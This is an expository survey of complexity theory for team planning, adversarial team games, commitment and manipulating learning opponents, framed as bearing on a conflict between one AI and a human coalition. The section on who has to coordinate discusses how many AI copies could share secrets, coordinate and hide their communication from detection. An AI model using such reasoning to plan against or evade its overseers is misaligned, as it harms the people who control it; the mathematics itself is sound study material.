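*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own coordinates but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. A state is a pair of positions, so a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 states. Each step carries a small penalty for the team, so the best plan brings the robots together soonest on average.

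A policy, or strategy, specifies what an agent does after each sequence of observations it might make. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent. The formal problem is to decide whether any joint policy earns an expected total reward of at least some number K. The agents or a central computer can work out the joint policy in advance, and the agents have to act separately only when they carry it out.

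An agent with O possible observations has one situation to plan for at the first step, O at the second, O² at the third and so on. Over a horizon of h steps that makes (O^h − 1)/(O − 1) situations. With A actions to choose from in each, the agent has A^((O^h − 1)/(O − 1)) deterministic policies, a formula that Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, derive by drawing each policy as a tree. With three actions and two observations, the numbers are:

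| Horizon | Situations to plan for | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

Adding one step to the horizon roughly squares the number of policies each agent has, but the count alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Aras and colleagues, for example, describe every policy in the horizon-4 row as a selection from just 777 sequences of actions and observations. Theorists needed a reduction to rule out every shortcut.

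### Why two agents are enough

Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

The easier half of the proof shows that a computer can check a proposed joint policy in exponential time. Once the policy is fixed, the computer can treat the team as one agent that receives all the observations. It calculates the probability and reward of each of the exponentially many sequences the team might observe, then adds up the rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

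The other half is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether tiles of a few types can legally cover a square grid. Rules specify which types may be side by side, which may be one above the other, and which type must be in the corner. The input gives the grid's width in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify a width of about a million, for a grid of about 1.1 trillion squares. This problem is NEXP-complete, because successive rows can represent the memory of a computer at successive moments.

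An earlier conference paper by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, with the same title, contains the simplest version of the reduction. A random process draws two squares of the grid and reveals one to each agent, a binary digit at a time. For the million-wide grid this takes 80 steps. Each agent then names a tile type for its own square. The team loses a point in any of these cases:

- both agents got the same square but named different tiles
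- the first agent got the corner and named the wrong tile for it
- the second agent's square is directly to the right of the first's or directly below it, and the rules forbid that pair of tiles

Otherwise the team scores zero. If a legal tiling exists, the agents can memorise it and never lose a point. Conversely, suppose a joint policy never loses a point. Neither agent knows which square the other received, so each agent's answer can depend only on its own square. Each agent's policy therefore amounts to a complete tiling. The same-square check forces the two tilings to be identical, and the other checks force them to be legal. The team can therefore guarantee a score of zero exactly when a legal tiling exists.

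The Dec-POMDP has to stay small for this to count as a reduction, so its states can't record which of the roughly 10²⁴ possible pairs of squares came up. They record only how the two squares relate, which takes little memory. For example, the process can check that one column number is one more than another by comparing their binary digits from the right. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100), the pairs of digits are 1 and 0, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1. Adding one always produces this pattern, with any remaining digits equal, so the process only has to store whether the pattern has held so far.

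The proof requires that each agent see only its own square. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that agents who knew both squares could fake a tiling. If they saw that the squares were the same, they could give a prearranged answer without having a consistent tiling.

In this simple version, some facts about the state are hidden from both agents. The 2002 paper proved that two-agent planning is NEXP-hard even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. In that construction, the agents must name their tiles and then repeat back the digits of their squares. The process stores one digit of each square and penalises an agent that gets it wrong. An agent doesn't know which of its digits is stored, so it has to report all of them truthfully.

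Since NEXP is provably larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem, even if P equals NP. The hardness results for Nash equilibria, by contrast, depend on the unproven assumption that End-of-Line is hard. If, as conjectured, NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, then the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

Planning for a team is hard partly because its members can remember past observations. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *Competition adds complexity* that if each agent reacts only to its latest observation, planning is NP-complete for both a single agent and a team. With full memory, planning is PSPACE-complete for a single agent and NEXP-complete for a team.

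### Endless horizons and approximate plans

Team planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves the problem on every input. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that this kind of planning is undecidable even for one agent in a partly observed world. Their result extends to teams because adding a teammate whose actions have no effect turns a one-agent problem into a team problem.

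A coalition would usually settle for a nearly optimal plan, and the tiling proof establishes little about such plans. In the million-wide grid, a tiling with one bad pair of neighbours loses a point only when the process draws that pair, about once in 10²⁴ attempts, so the flawed plan is nearly perfect for practical purposes.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, addressed approximation by modelling teams as participants in a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a questioner with limited computing power tests a claim by asking random questions of several powerful respondents who can't confer. László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown that any claim in NEXP can be tested this way. The questions are designed so that respondents defending a true claim always pass, while those defending a false one usually contradict each other.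 The team's best possible score is therefore much higher when the claim is true, so even a rough estimate of that score would show whether it is. Goldman and Zilberstein summarise the result as showing that approximating the best joint policy is still a NEXP problem. Like the results on equilibria, this one applies to the worst case.

### What talking changes

Suppose that after every step each agent instantly tells all the others what it has just observed, with no loss of reward. Everyone then has the same history, which in the two-agent case is a sequence of observation pairs (o₁, o₂). A single agent could receive these pairs as its observations and choose pairs of actions (a₁, a₂), with the same states, probabilities and rewards. The team can carry out any policy this single agent could follow, because each member can use the shared history to look up the chosen pair and perform its own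 half. The single agent can also do anything the team could. The team's problem is therefore a POMDP, and its complexity drops from NEXP to PSPACE. If the pairs of observations reveal the full state, the complexity drops further, to P.

A large team's problem is still large after the agents are merged into one. With 100 members and two actions each, the imaginary agent has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ actions, one for each cell of the 100-player table.

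Free and instant communication is also a strong assumption. Goldman and Zilberstein list bandwidth and the risk of revealing information to competitors among the costs of sending a message. Allowing costly messages didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. This is consistent with the merging argument, because a team whose messages cost more than they are worth faces the same problem as a team that can't communicate. Delay matters too. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents who share their information every K steps, and the algorithm's state space grows doubly exponentially with K.

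Planning is easier for some teams because their members barely affect one another, but Allen and Zilberstein found in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that relaxing this independence even slightly can make the problem NEXP-hard again.

### Adding opponents

Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied two teams with at least two members each. They asked whether one team has policies that give all its members a positive expected reward no matter what the other team does. This problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time with a subroutine that instantly answers questions in NP. The subroutine is there to check that the opponents have no reply that defeats the exponentially long plan the team has written down.

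They proved this with a longer tiling game. The first team has to tile a square whose bottom row cannot start a second legal square, and the second team tries to tile such a second square. Each team needs two members for the checks to work, because a lone player would see all the squares that come up and could cheat.

This requirement excludes one player against a team, the case closest to an AI facing a coalition. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left the exact complexity of that case open, and Allen still described it as open in 2015. Allen did prove that a related version, for teams of any size, is also NEXP^NP-complete. In that version, a plan only has to work against opponents who are themselves doing well, which rules out opponents who would ruin themselves to hurt the other side.

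Even without an exact answer, we can see that guaranteeing a lone player's safety against everything a team might do is at least as hard as the team's own planning problem. Suppose the lone player has no useful actions and wants to know whether it is safe. It is safe if the team has no joint plan that beats it, so answering the question means solving the team's Dec-POMDP.

With no limit on the length of the game, the question can become undecidable. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001) proved this for games in general in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*. Lecture notes by Demaine and Heroor (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, explain a version with two teammates against one opponent, which can be built from any computer program. To win, each teammate must recite, one symbol at a time, a complete record of the program running until it stops. The opponent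 controls how fast each teammate moves through the record, and neither teammate knows the other's position. When both are at the same place, they must give the same symbol. When one is exactly one stage ahead, the later stage must follow from the earlier one. Because the teammates can't tell which rule is being applied, they can be sure of winning only by reciting a true record. A complete true record exists only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

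The game needs only a small, fixed amount of memory to make these checks, however long the record is, so it has finitely many positions. Such a game would always be solvable in principle if everyone could see everything.

*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) reduced the construction to a game with a fixed set of states. In each round, the lone player sees the state and enters two bits. Each teammate sees one of these bits and replies with one bit. Whether the teammates can force a win is undecidable. The paper then built the same structure out of corridors and guarded doorways, and showed that whether a team can force a win is also undecidable in suitably designed levels of Team Fortress 2, Mario Kart and Super Smash Brothers Brawl.

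These theorems apply only to contests that can go on forever, which makes them less relevant to real conflicts. If the number of moves is limited, the problem is decidable, though it can be NEXP-complete even with a single round.

Games also stay decidable if the players' knowledge is nested, so that each group knows everything the next one knows. Peterson, Reif and Azhar call these hierarchical games and proved that each additional group with its own information can add another exponential to the difficulty. Starting from 5, one exponential gives 2⁵ = 32, a second gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a third gives a number with about 1.3 billion digits.

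### Forgetful players and poker

A team that can't talk is mathematically equivalent to one player with a bad memory, which game theorists call imperfect recall. For example, a player might look at one card, make a decision, forget the card, then look at another and make another decision. Planning for this player is exactly the same task as planning for two teammates who each see one card.

Perfect recall makes planning much easier. A set of linear equations about as large as the game tree can describe all the randomised strategies of a player who never forgets, and poker programs depend on this. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that without perfect recall no such compact description exists unless P = NP, and that finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for a team of two. This result can't be compared directly with the NEXP results for Dec-POMDPs, because the inputs differ.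 Koller and Megiddo measure difficulty against the size of the whole game tree, which can be exponentially larger than the tables that define a Dec-POMDP. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) builds on Koller and Megiddo's work.

Hidden information multiplies the possibilities even for a single player. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards. Before anyone has bet or any shared cards have appeared, a player facing one opponent has 1,225 possible opposing hands to consider. With two opponents there are about 1.4 million combinations of hands, and with five about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. These cases all look the same to the player, who has to choose one action for all of them and so can't deal with them one at a time, as a chess program can with positions. The right choice also depends on other hands the player might have held, because if a player bets only with strong cards,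 opponents learn to fold whenever that player bets.

The growth is much worse for a team. Zhang and colleagues measured it in Kuhn poker, a toy game with one card per player and a single round of betting. In their three-player version, two players secretly form a team against the third but can't show each other their cards. The last two columns of this table give the number of nodes in a graph that represents all of each side's strategies.

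| Cards in the deck | Ways the game can end | Lone player's graph | Team's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 37 | 487 |
| 4 | 312 | 49 | 2,100 |
| 6 | 1,560 | 73 | 54,255 |
| 8 | 4,368 | 97 | 1,783,926 |

Each new card adds 12 nodes to the lone player's graph, while going from three cards to eight makes the team's graph more than 3,600 times as large. The team's graph grows faster because one teammate has to interpret the other's bets without seeing the cards behind them. When a player bets, the partner can infer that the player holds one of the cards that call for a bet under the plan. The plan therefore has to specify an action for every card the player could hold. With eight cards and two possible actions, the first player's opening move alone has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of instructions.

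A game can be solved with less work than building its graph would take, though. With 12 cards, the graph method ran out of memory, but an older method that searches directly for good team strategies solved the game in under two seconds.

The lone player has to work with the large graph even though their own is small, because finding a strategy that is safe against the team requires considering what the team could do.

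### The value of a shared secret

Agreeing on a random secret beforehand can be extremely valuable to teammates who can't talk during a game. Suppose n teammates each pick 0 or 1 without communicating, while an opponent tries to guess their pick. The team wins if all its members pick the same number and the opponent guesses the other one.

If the teammates share a secret coin toss, they all pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. They always agree, and the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time.

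Without the coin, each member has to randomise alone. If member i picks 1 with probability pᵢ, the chance that everyone picks 1 is the product of all the pᵢ, and the chance that everyone picks 0 is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). An opponent who knows these probabilities guesses whichever outcome is more likely, which leaves the team with the smaller of the two chances. The product of the two chances is the product of the terms pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), each of which is at most 1/4. It is therefore at most (1/4)ⁿ, so the smaller chance is at most (1/2)ⁿ. The members reach this limit if each tosses their own fair coin.

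| Team size | Wins with a shared secret coin | Wins without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | about 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ % |

The team without a coin loses because its members lack a piece of common information. More computing power would not help, because the best strategy is trivial to find in both cases.

Bernhard von Stengel and Koller introduced the general theory of such games in 1997. Their team-maxmin equilibrium is the best result that teammates can guarantee against an opponent when each randomises independently. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team, and the worst can be far worse. In the guessing game with two or more teammates, one equilibrium has every teammate picking 1 and the opponent guessing 1. The team never wins, but no member can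 improve the result alone, because switching to 0 would only mean that the teammates' picks no longer match.

It also matters which side commits first. If the opponent had to announce how likely it was to guess each number before the team chose, the teammates could all pick the less likely number and win at least half the time without a coin. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which side reveals its randomised strategy first. Leonard Schulman and Umesh Vazirani studied how much the order can matter for teams.

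In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2017) compared teams that can talk throughout a game, teams that can only coordinate beforehand, and teams that can do neither. They found that the loss from poor coordination can grow without limit as game trees get larger.

Whether a shared secret also makes planning easier depends on the game. It does in a one-move game with all the payoffs in a table, because the team can act like a single player choosing a row, and linear programming finds the best strategy in polynomial time. Basilico and colleagues (2016) report in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that without the secret, even estimating the team's best guaranteed payoff is hard in the worst case.

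In longer games, the teammates learn different things after agreeing on their secret, and the advantage disappears. Zhang and colleagues list planning with and without shared secrets as NP-complete against a single opponent. They proved that, if certain complexity classes differ as most theorists expect, both problems become harder against another team, and planning without shared secrets is then the harder of the two.

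Finding just any equilibrium can be much easier. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) reports that an algorithm can find an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-move adversarial team game in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. But that equilibrium might be bad for the team, like the one in which everybody picks 1 and loses.

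### Who has to coordinate

In a conflict between one AI and many people, the Dec-POMDP theorem most obviously limits the people. In the worst cases, they couldn't compute their best joint plan even if they had a powerful computer to do the planning.

An AI that gathers all its information in one place doesn't have this problem on its own side, but one that acts through thousands of copies might. If the copies can pool what they see much faster than events unfold, they are close to the single merged agent. Otherwise they are like the forgetful player from the poker example, and planning for them is NEXP-hard in the worst case, just as it is for people. Running the same program doesn't avoid this hardness, because the theorem already assumes that the agents trust one another completely and plan together in advance. Copies of a program could come close to meeting these assumptions. A large group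 of people would probably fall well short, so it would face greater difficulties than the theorem implies.

Copies can also share a secret easily, since a developer or the AI itself can give them all the same random numbers before they separate. People can do this too, but they have to keep the secret. A coalition can still benefit from coordinating in advance without perfect security. Suppose 100 people in the guessing game share a coin toss, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it to the opponent. The toss stays secret about 37% of the time, so the team wins about 18% of its games. That is much worse than the 50% it would win if nobody revealed the toss, but far better than it would do with no secret at all.

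The advantage could shrink if the AI had to hide. Copies that exchanged a lot of data might be detected, and copies that didn't communicate would each have to act only on what they had seen themselves.

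## Proofs about exploiting opponents whose behaviour is known or learnable

To win, a planner needs a good response to what its opponents do, whether or not they are in equilibrium. How hard that response is to compute depends on whether the opponents follow fixed strategies that the planner knows, watch the planner and respond, or learn from experience.

### Opponents with fixed, known strategies

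If the planner knows how every opponent will act, or randomise, in every situation, it can treat their moves as chance events, like dice rolls. If the game tree is also small enough to write out, the planner can find its best response by working backwards from its last decisions. At each decision, it lists the positions it might be in, weights them by how likely the opponents' strategies are to lead there, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. The work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree, provided the planner never forgets what it has seen. Extra opponents make the problem harder only by making the tree bigger.

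The tree of a long game is usually too big to write out, so theorists describe the game by its states and the probabilities of moving between them. If the planner always sees the current state, it can find the best policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this problem is P-complete, or among the hardest in P, so splitting it among many processors probably can't speed it up dramatically in the worst case.

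A planner that sees only part of the state faces a POMDP, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. The problem is this hard even when the opponents only toss coins. For example, a logical formula might have 100 variables and 100 clauses, where each clause is a short list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. The game secretly draws one clause. The planner and a coin then take turns setting the variables to true or false, with the planner seeing each toss, and the planner wins if the final values satisfy the drawn clause. The game has only about 20,000 states, because a state records only the drawn clause, the next variable and whether the clause is satisfied yet. But the planner can be certain of winning only if it has a rule for setting its 50 variables that satisfies every clause however the coin sets the other 50. Deciding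 whether such a rule exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Like the tiling game for teams, this construction proves little about nearly optimal play, because a rule that fails on one clause for one sequence of tosses loses only about once in 10¹⁷ games.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that unlimited preparation probably wouldn't help in the worst cases, because carrying out an optimal policy would still take too much memory or computing time during play. A planner could restrict itself to policies that a short program can carry out. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports that finding the best of these is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the exact expected reward of one such policy is hard, but the planner can estimate it by simulating the contest many times.

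The number of opponents matters more when the list of states is too long to write down. If each of 100 opponents can be either calm or alarmed, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combined states, even though a page or two might describe how each opponent's mood changes. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues point out in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) that for some very compact descriptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy, a result that doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

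Even this one-planner problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon prove this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* for several ways of adding up rewards, including discounting, where later rewards count for less. But their proof is about whether any plan can beat an exact threshold. If each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.0043 to a total that could reach 100, so a planner could ignore those later steps and lose almost nothing.

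### Opponents who see a commitment and respond

The simplest model of opponents who respond is the Stackelberg game. A leader announces a strategy and sticks to it, and a follower sees the strategy and plays a best response. The leader may randomise, in which case the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome.

For example, an inspector decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first.

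| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 4, 0 | 0, −4 |
| Don't inspect | 5, 0 | 1, 2 |

Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 whatever the firm does. Without a commitment, the inspector therefore never inspects, the firm cheats, and the inspector gets 1. If the inspector commits to inspecting with probability q, cheating earns the firm 2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q, so the firm has no reason to cheat once q reaches 1/3. The inspector then gets 5 − q, or about 4.67. At exactly 1/3 the firm is indifferent, and theorists usually assume it breaks the tie in the inspector's favour. Inspecting 34% of the time would remove the tie and still earn the inspector 4.66.

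The most a leader can earn this way is the Stackelberg value, V. It is never lower than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could commit to its equilibrium strategy.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that a leader facing one follower can compute the best commitment in polynomial time. Their method solves one linear program for each action the follower might take, and the leader picks the best result. In the inspection game, one program maximises 5 − q subject to the firm preferring to comply, which gives 4.67. The other maximises 1 − q subject to the firm preferring to cheat, which gives 1. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the method and shows that the problem stays in P if the leader can also promise payments.

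Conitzer and Sandholm also found that the problem becomes NP-hard with three players. Once the leader commits, the two followers play a game between themselves, so the leader has to work out which equilibrium they will reach. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, the problem is NP-hard with two followers even if the leader has only one action and decides only the payments. Approximation can also be hard. For polymatrix games, *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) cites a proof that the problem is not in Poly-APX, even with two followers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1/n of the best payoff in a game of size n, or 1/n², or one over any other polynomial in n.

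If the leader can send each follower a private recommendation, the followers can play a correlated equilibrium, and linear programming finds the leader's best commitment for any number of players. The running time is polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, but that table is unmanageably large for 100 players.

A single follower is also hard to plan for if the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. If the follower could be any of 30 types, each with three possible replies, the leader would have to solve a linear program for each of about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of replies. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard, and *Responding to Promises* (2024) notes that even finding a sufficiently good approximation appears to be NP-hard. It adds that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for a follower who merely chooses better actions more often than worse ones, a common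 model of human behaviour. Somewhat irrational opponents may therefore be harder to plan for optimally than perfectly rational ones.

### What a planner can easily take from a learner

Most opponents don't see a commitment, but they can learn from repeated play. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, had the opponent's moves stayed the same. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

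The best-known no-regret rule is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It adds up what each action would have earned so far and gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to η times that total, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, an action 20 points ahead of another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be played. Hedge is one of the mean-based rules, which almost never play an action whose total is far below the highest.

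Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a planner can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that another action, or a mix of others, always matches or beats. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that the planner can do this by playing the same Stackelberg strategy in every round. With one opponent, the planner can compute that strategy in polynomial time.

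The planner does need to know the learner's payoffs. Otherwise it may have to find the right commitment by trial and error, and *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with M actions in which this takes a number of rounds exponential in M against a mean-based learner, whatever the planner's computing power. The guarantee also weakens against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the planner gets less than V per round. The planner can still guarantee a different benchmark, based on the learners playing a correlated equilibrium after seeing its commitment.

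A planner can often do much better than V by changing its behaviour over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan show this with a game like the one below, where the planner's payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the planner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If the planner plays Bottom exactly half the time, the learner is willing to play Right, and the planner's wins and losses cancel out, so V = 0.

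Now suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always plays whichever action has the best total so far. The planner plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds. Left reaches a total of 500, Middle falls to −5,000 and Right stays at 0, so the learner plays Left. The planner then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after 500 rounds, but Middle needs all 5,000 remaining rounds to catch up with Right. For the last 4,500 rounds the learner plays Right and the planner earns 2 each time, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that this kind of plan earns nearly 1 per round against any mean-based learner, if the 0.1 is replaced by a small enough number and the game is long enough.

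Another example needs even less planning. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), a planner with three actions earns 1 when its action matches the learner's, while the learner does best by staying one action ahead in a cycle. The best fixed strategy earns the planner 1/3 per round. The learner adjusts gradually using online gradient descent, a standard learning rule. The planner waits until the learner has fully moved to the next action, switches to match it, and repeats. In a simulation of about 100,000 rounds, this earned 0.498 per round.

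Manipulation also works in some practical settings. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a seller can design auctions that take the entire surplus from a buyer who uses standard learning algorithms.

### Why the best manipulation is hard to compute

Deng, Schneider and Sivan reduced the planner's problem to steering a point through a space with one coordinate for each of the learner's running totals. They left open whether there was an efficient way to find the best route.

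Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied a planner facing a learner that uses Hedge. The planner knows both players' payoffs, the learning rate and the number of rounds, T. They proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in T can always find a sequence of actions that earns within cT of the best sequence, for some constant c > 0. In some games, a planner using such an algorithm therefore falls short of the best sequence by at least a fixed average amount per round, however long the game lasts. An earlier result covered only a learner that always plays its best action so far, and it ruled out only getting within a constant total of the best sequence.

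The constant c could be very small. Assos and colleagues start from a version of the travelling salesman problem where all distances are 1 or 2, and the known hardness result applies only to guaranteeing a tour less than about 0.19% longer than the shortest.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to a broad range of deterministic mean-based learners. The result holds even if the planner may randomise in each round and has to compete only with the best deterministic sequence.

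The proof starts from the problem of finding a large group of people in a network, no two of whom know each other. The learner has an action for each person and an "alarm" action for each pair of acquaintances. The planner can "activate" or "harvest" each person, and it earns 1 when it harvests someone while the learner is playing that person's action. After a setup phase, each person's action might have a total of −100 and each alarm a total of −150. Activating Ann 150 times raises her action to 50 and her alarms to 0, so the learner plays her action. Each harvest lowers her action's total by one, so the planner gets about 50 profitable rounds. But if the planner has already activated Ann's acquaintance Bob, their shared alarm reaches 150, the learner plays the alarm, and the planner earns nothing from Ann. To earn a lot, the planner has to find a large group of mutual strangers, which is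 NP-hard even to approximate.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's bounds imply that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee even 30% of the best reward in these games. The planner can always compute V, its guaranteed profit against one learner, but V may be a tiny share of what is available. With N people in the network, any fixed commitment earns at most 1/(2N) per round, while the best sequence can earn a constant amount per round however large N gets.

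The difficulty disappears in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that a planner in these games can simply play a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round, and its total payoff will fall short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. More elaborate planning has little to gain anyway, since *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) notes that the learner's regret also caps how much any planner can earn above the value of the game. By a standard bound, a Hedge learner with ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 has a regret of at most about 1,070 over a million rounds, or roughly 0.001 per round.

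Assos and colleagues list other cases with efficient algorithms, including games where each player has only two actions and learners with a small memory.

### Learning rules that planners can't manipulate

In the 10,000-round example, the learner had no regret, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. But in each of the 4,500 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1. Theorists call this kind of loss swap regret. It is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing every use of each action with the best alternative for that action, which in this example is 4,500.

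Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the planner can't earn more than V per round in the long run. The argument groups the rounds by the learner's action and averages the planner's behaviour within each group. If swap regret is low, the learner's action in each group must be close to a best response to that average. The planner therefore did about as well in those rounds as it would have by committing to the average strategy, which earns at most V. Efficient rules with low swap regret have existed since 2005, and later work showed that, among no-regret rules for one-move games, low-swap-regret rules are the only ones that planners can't manipulate.

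Learners are harder to protect from manipulation in games with several moves or private information, because the number of complete strategies can be exponential in the size of the game. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a proof that no learner can keep the strongest form of swap regret low in such games within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the accuracy required. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues defined a weaker form, profile swap regret, and proved that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. Their learning algorithm runs in polynomial time and limits the planner's total gain above V to a constant times √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions of the game and T is the number of rounds. If d is 100 and there are a million rounds, the limit is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, ignoring the constant. Calculating the profile swap regret of a finished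 series of games is NP-hard, even though the algorithm can keep it low.

These results cover one planner against one learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) found that several learners can each have low swap regret and still be manipulated as a group. The paper gives rules that prevent this if all the learners follow them, but the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round.

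Collina and colleagues proved that this much computation is unavoidable in general. To any two-player game, they add a manipulator who sees both learners' current probabilities and can bet that one of them would gain by switching to a particular action. The bet pays whatever that learner would gain. A manipulator who repeats the same bet can't profit for long against no-regret learners. If the learners are also impossible to manipulate, no changing series of bets can profit either, so in most rounds neither learner would gain much by switching, and their strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium. Polynomial-time learning rules that are both no-regret and impossible to manipulate would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

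If the learners share a source of secret randomness, like the coin in the guessing game, they can act as a single learner, which restores the two-player protection. But the combined learner has an action for every combination of its members' actions, so this is practical only for small groups or games with convenient structure.

The planner still gets V when its opponent is perfectly protected from manipulation. In the inspection game, a firm with low swap regret can't be tricked into anything worse than complying, but it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get from an inspector who couldn't commit. The guarantees also hold only on average over many rounds, so they offer little protection against a planner that can do decisive harm in one round.

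When a planner faces a single opponent with known payoffs, computational hardness does more to limit the size of the planner's gain than to prevent any gain. When the planner faces a coalition, it may struggle even to compute a good strategy to commit to, but the coalition's members may also struggle to compute rules that protect them as a group.

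## What the hardness proofs assume

Most of the proofs so far show that no fast algorithm exists if a particular conjecture is true. Some of these conjectures are better supported than others. In October 2026 AI models refuted one of them, and OpenAI has announced a proof of another. The table sorts the main results by what they assume.

| Assumption | What it makes hard | Status in December 2026 |
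|---|---|---|
| None | Planning for teammates who see different things; team games of unlimited length; finding equilibria by asking questions or exchanging messages | Proved |
| P ≠ PSPACE | Computing a best response in a partly observed world | Open |
| P ≠ NP | Finding an equilibrium with a guaranteed payoff; the best commitment against two followers; the best manipulation of a learner | Open |
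| P ≠ PPAD | Finding a Nash equilibrium, or a correlated one in some games with huge strategy spaces | Open |
| PPAD-ETH | Finding a two-player equilibrium with a small fixed error | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | Finding a roughly best two-player equilibrium | Refuted in October 2026 |

Each open assumption implies the ones above it, so the results become less secure further down the table.

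The proof that team planning is hard needs no conjecture, because theorists can prove that more time lets computers solve more problems. That argument uses a program D that reads another program's code, runs that program for 2ⁿ steps with the same code as input, where n is the code's length, and then gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer on the program's own code, provided the code is padded enough for the run to finish within 2ⁿ steps. D's problem is in NEXP, and team planning is at least as hard as anything in NEXP, so no polynomial-time program can solve team planning either.

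### Evidence for the open assumptions

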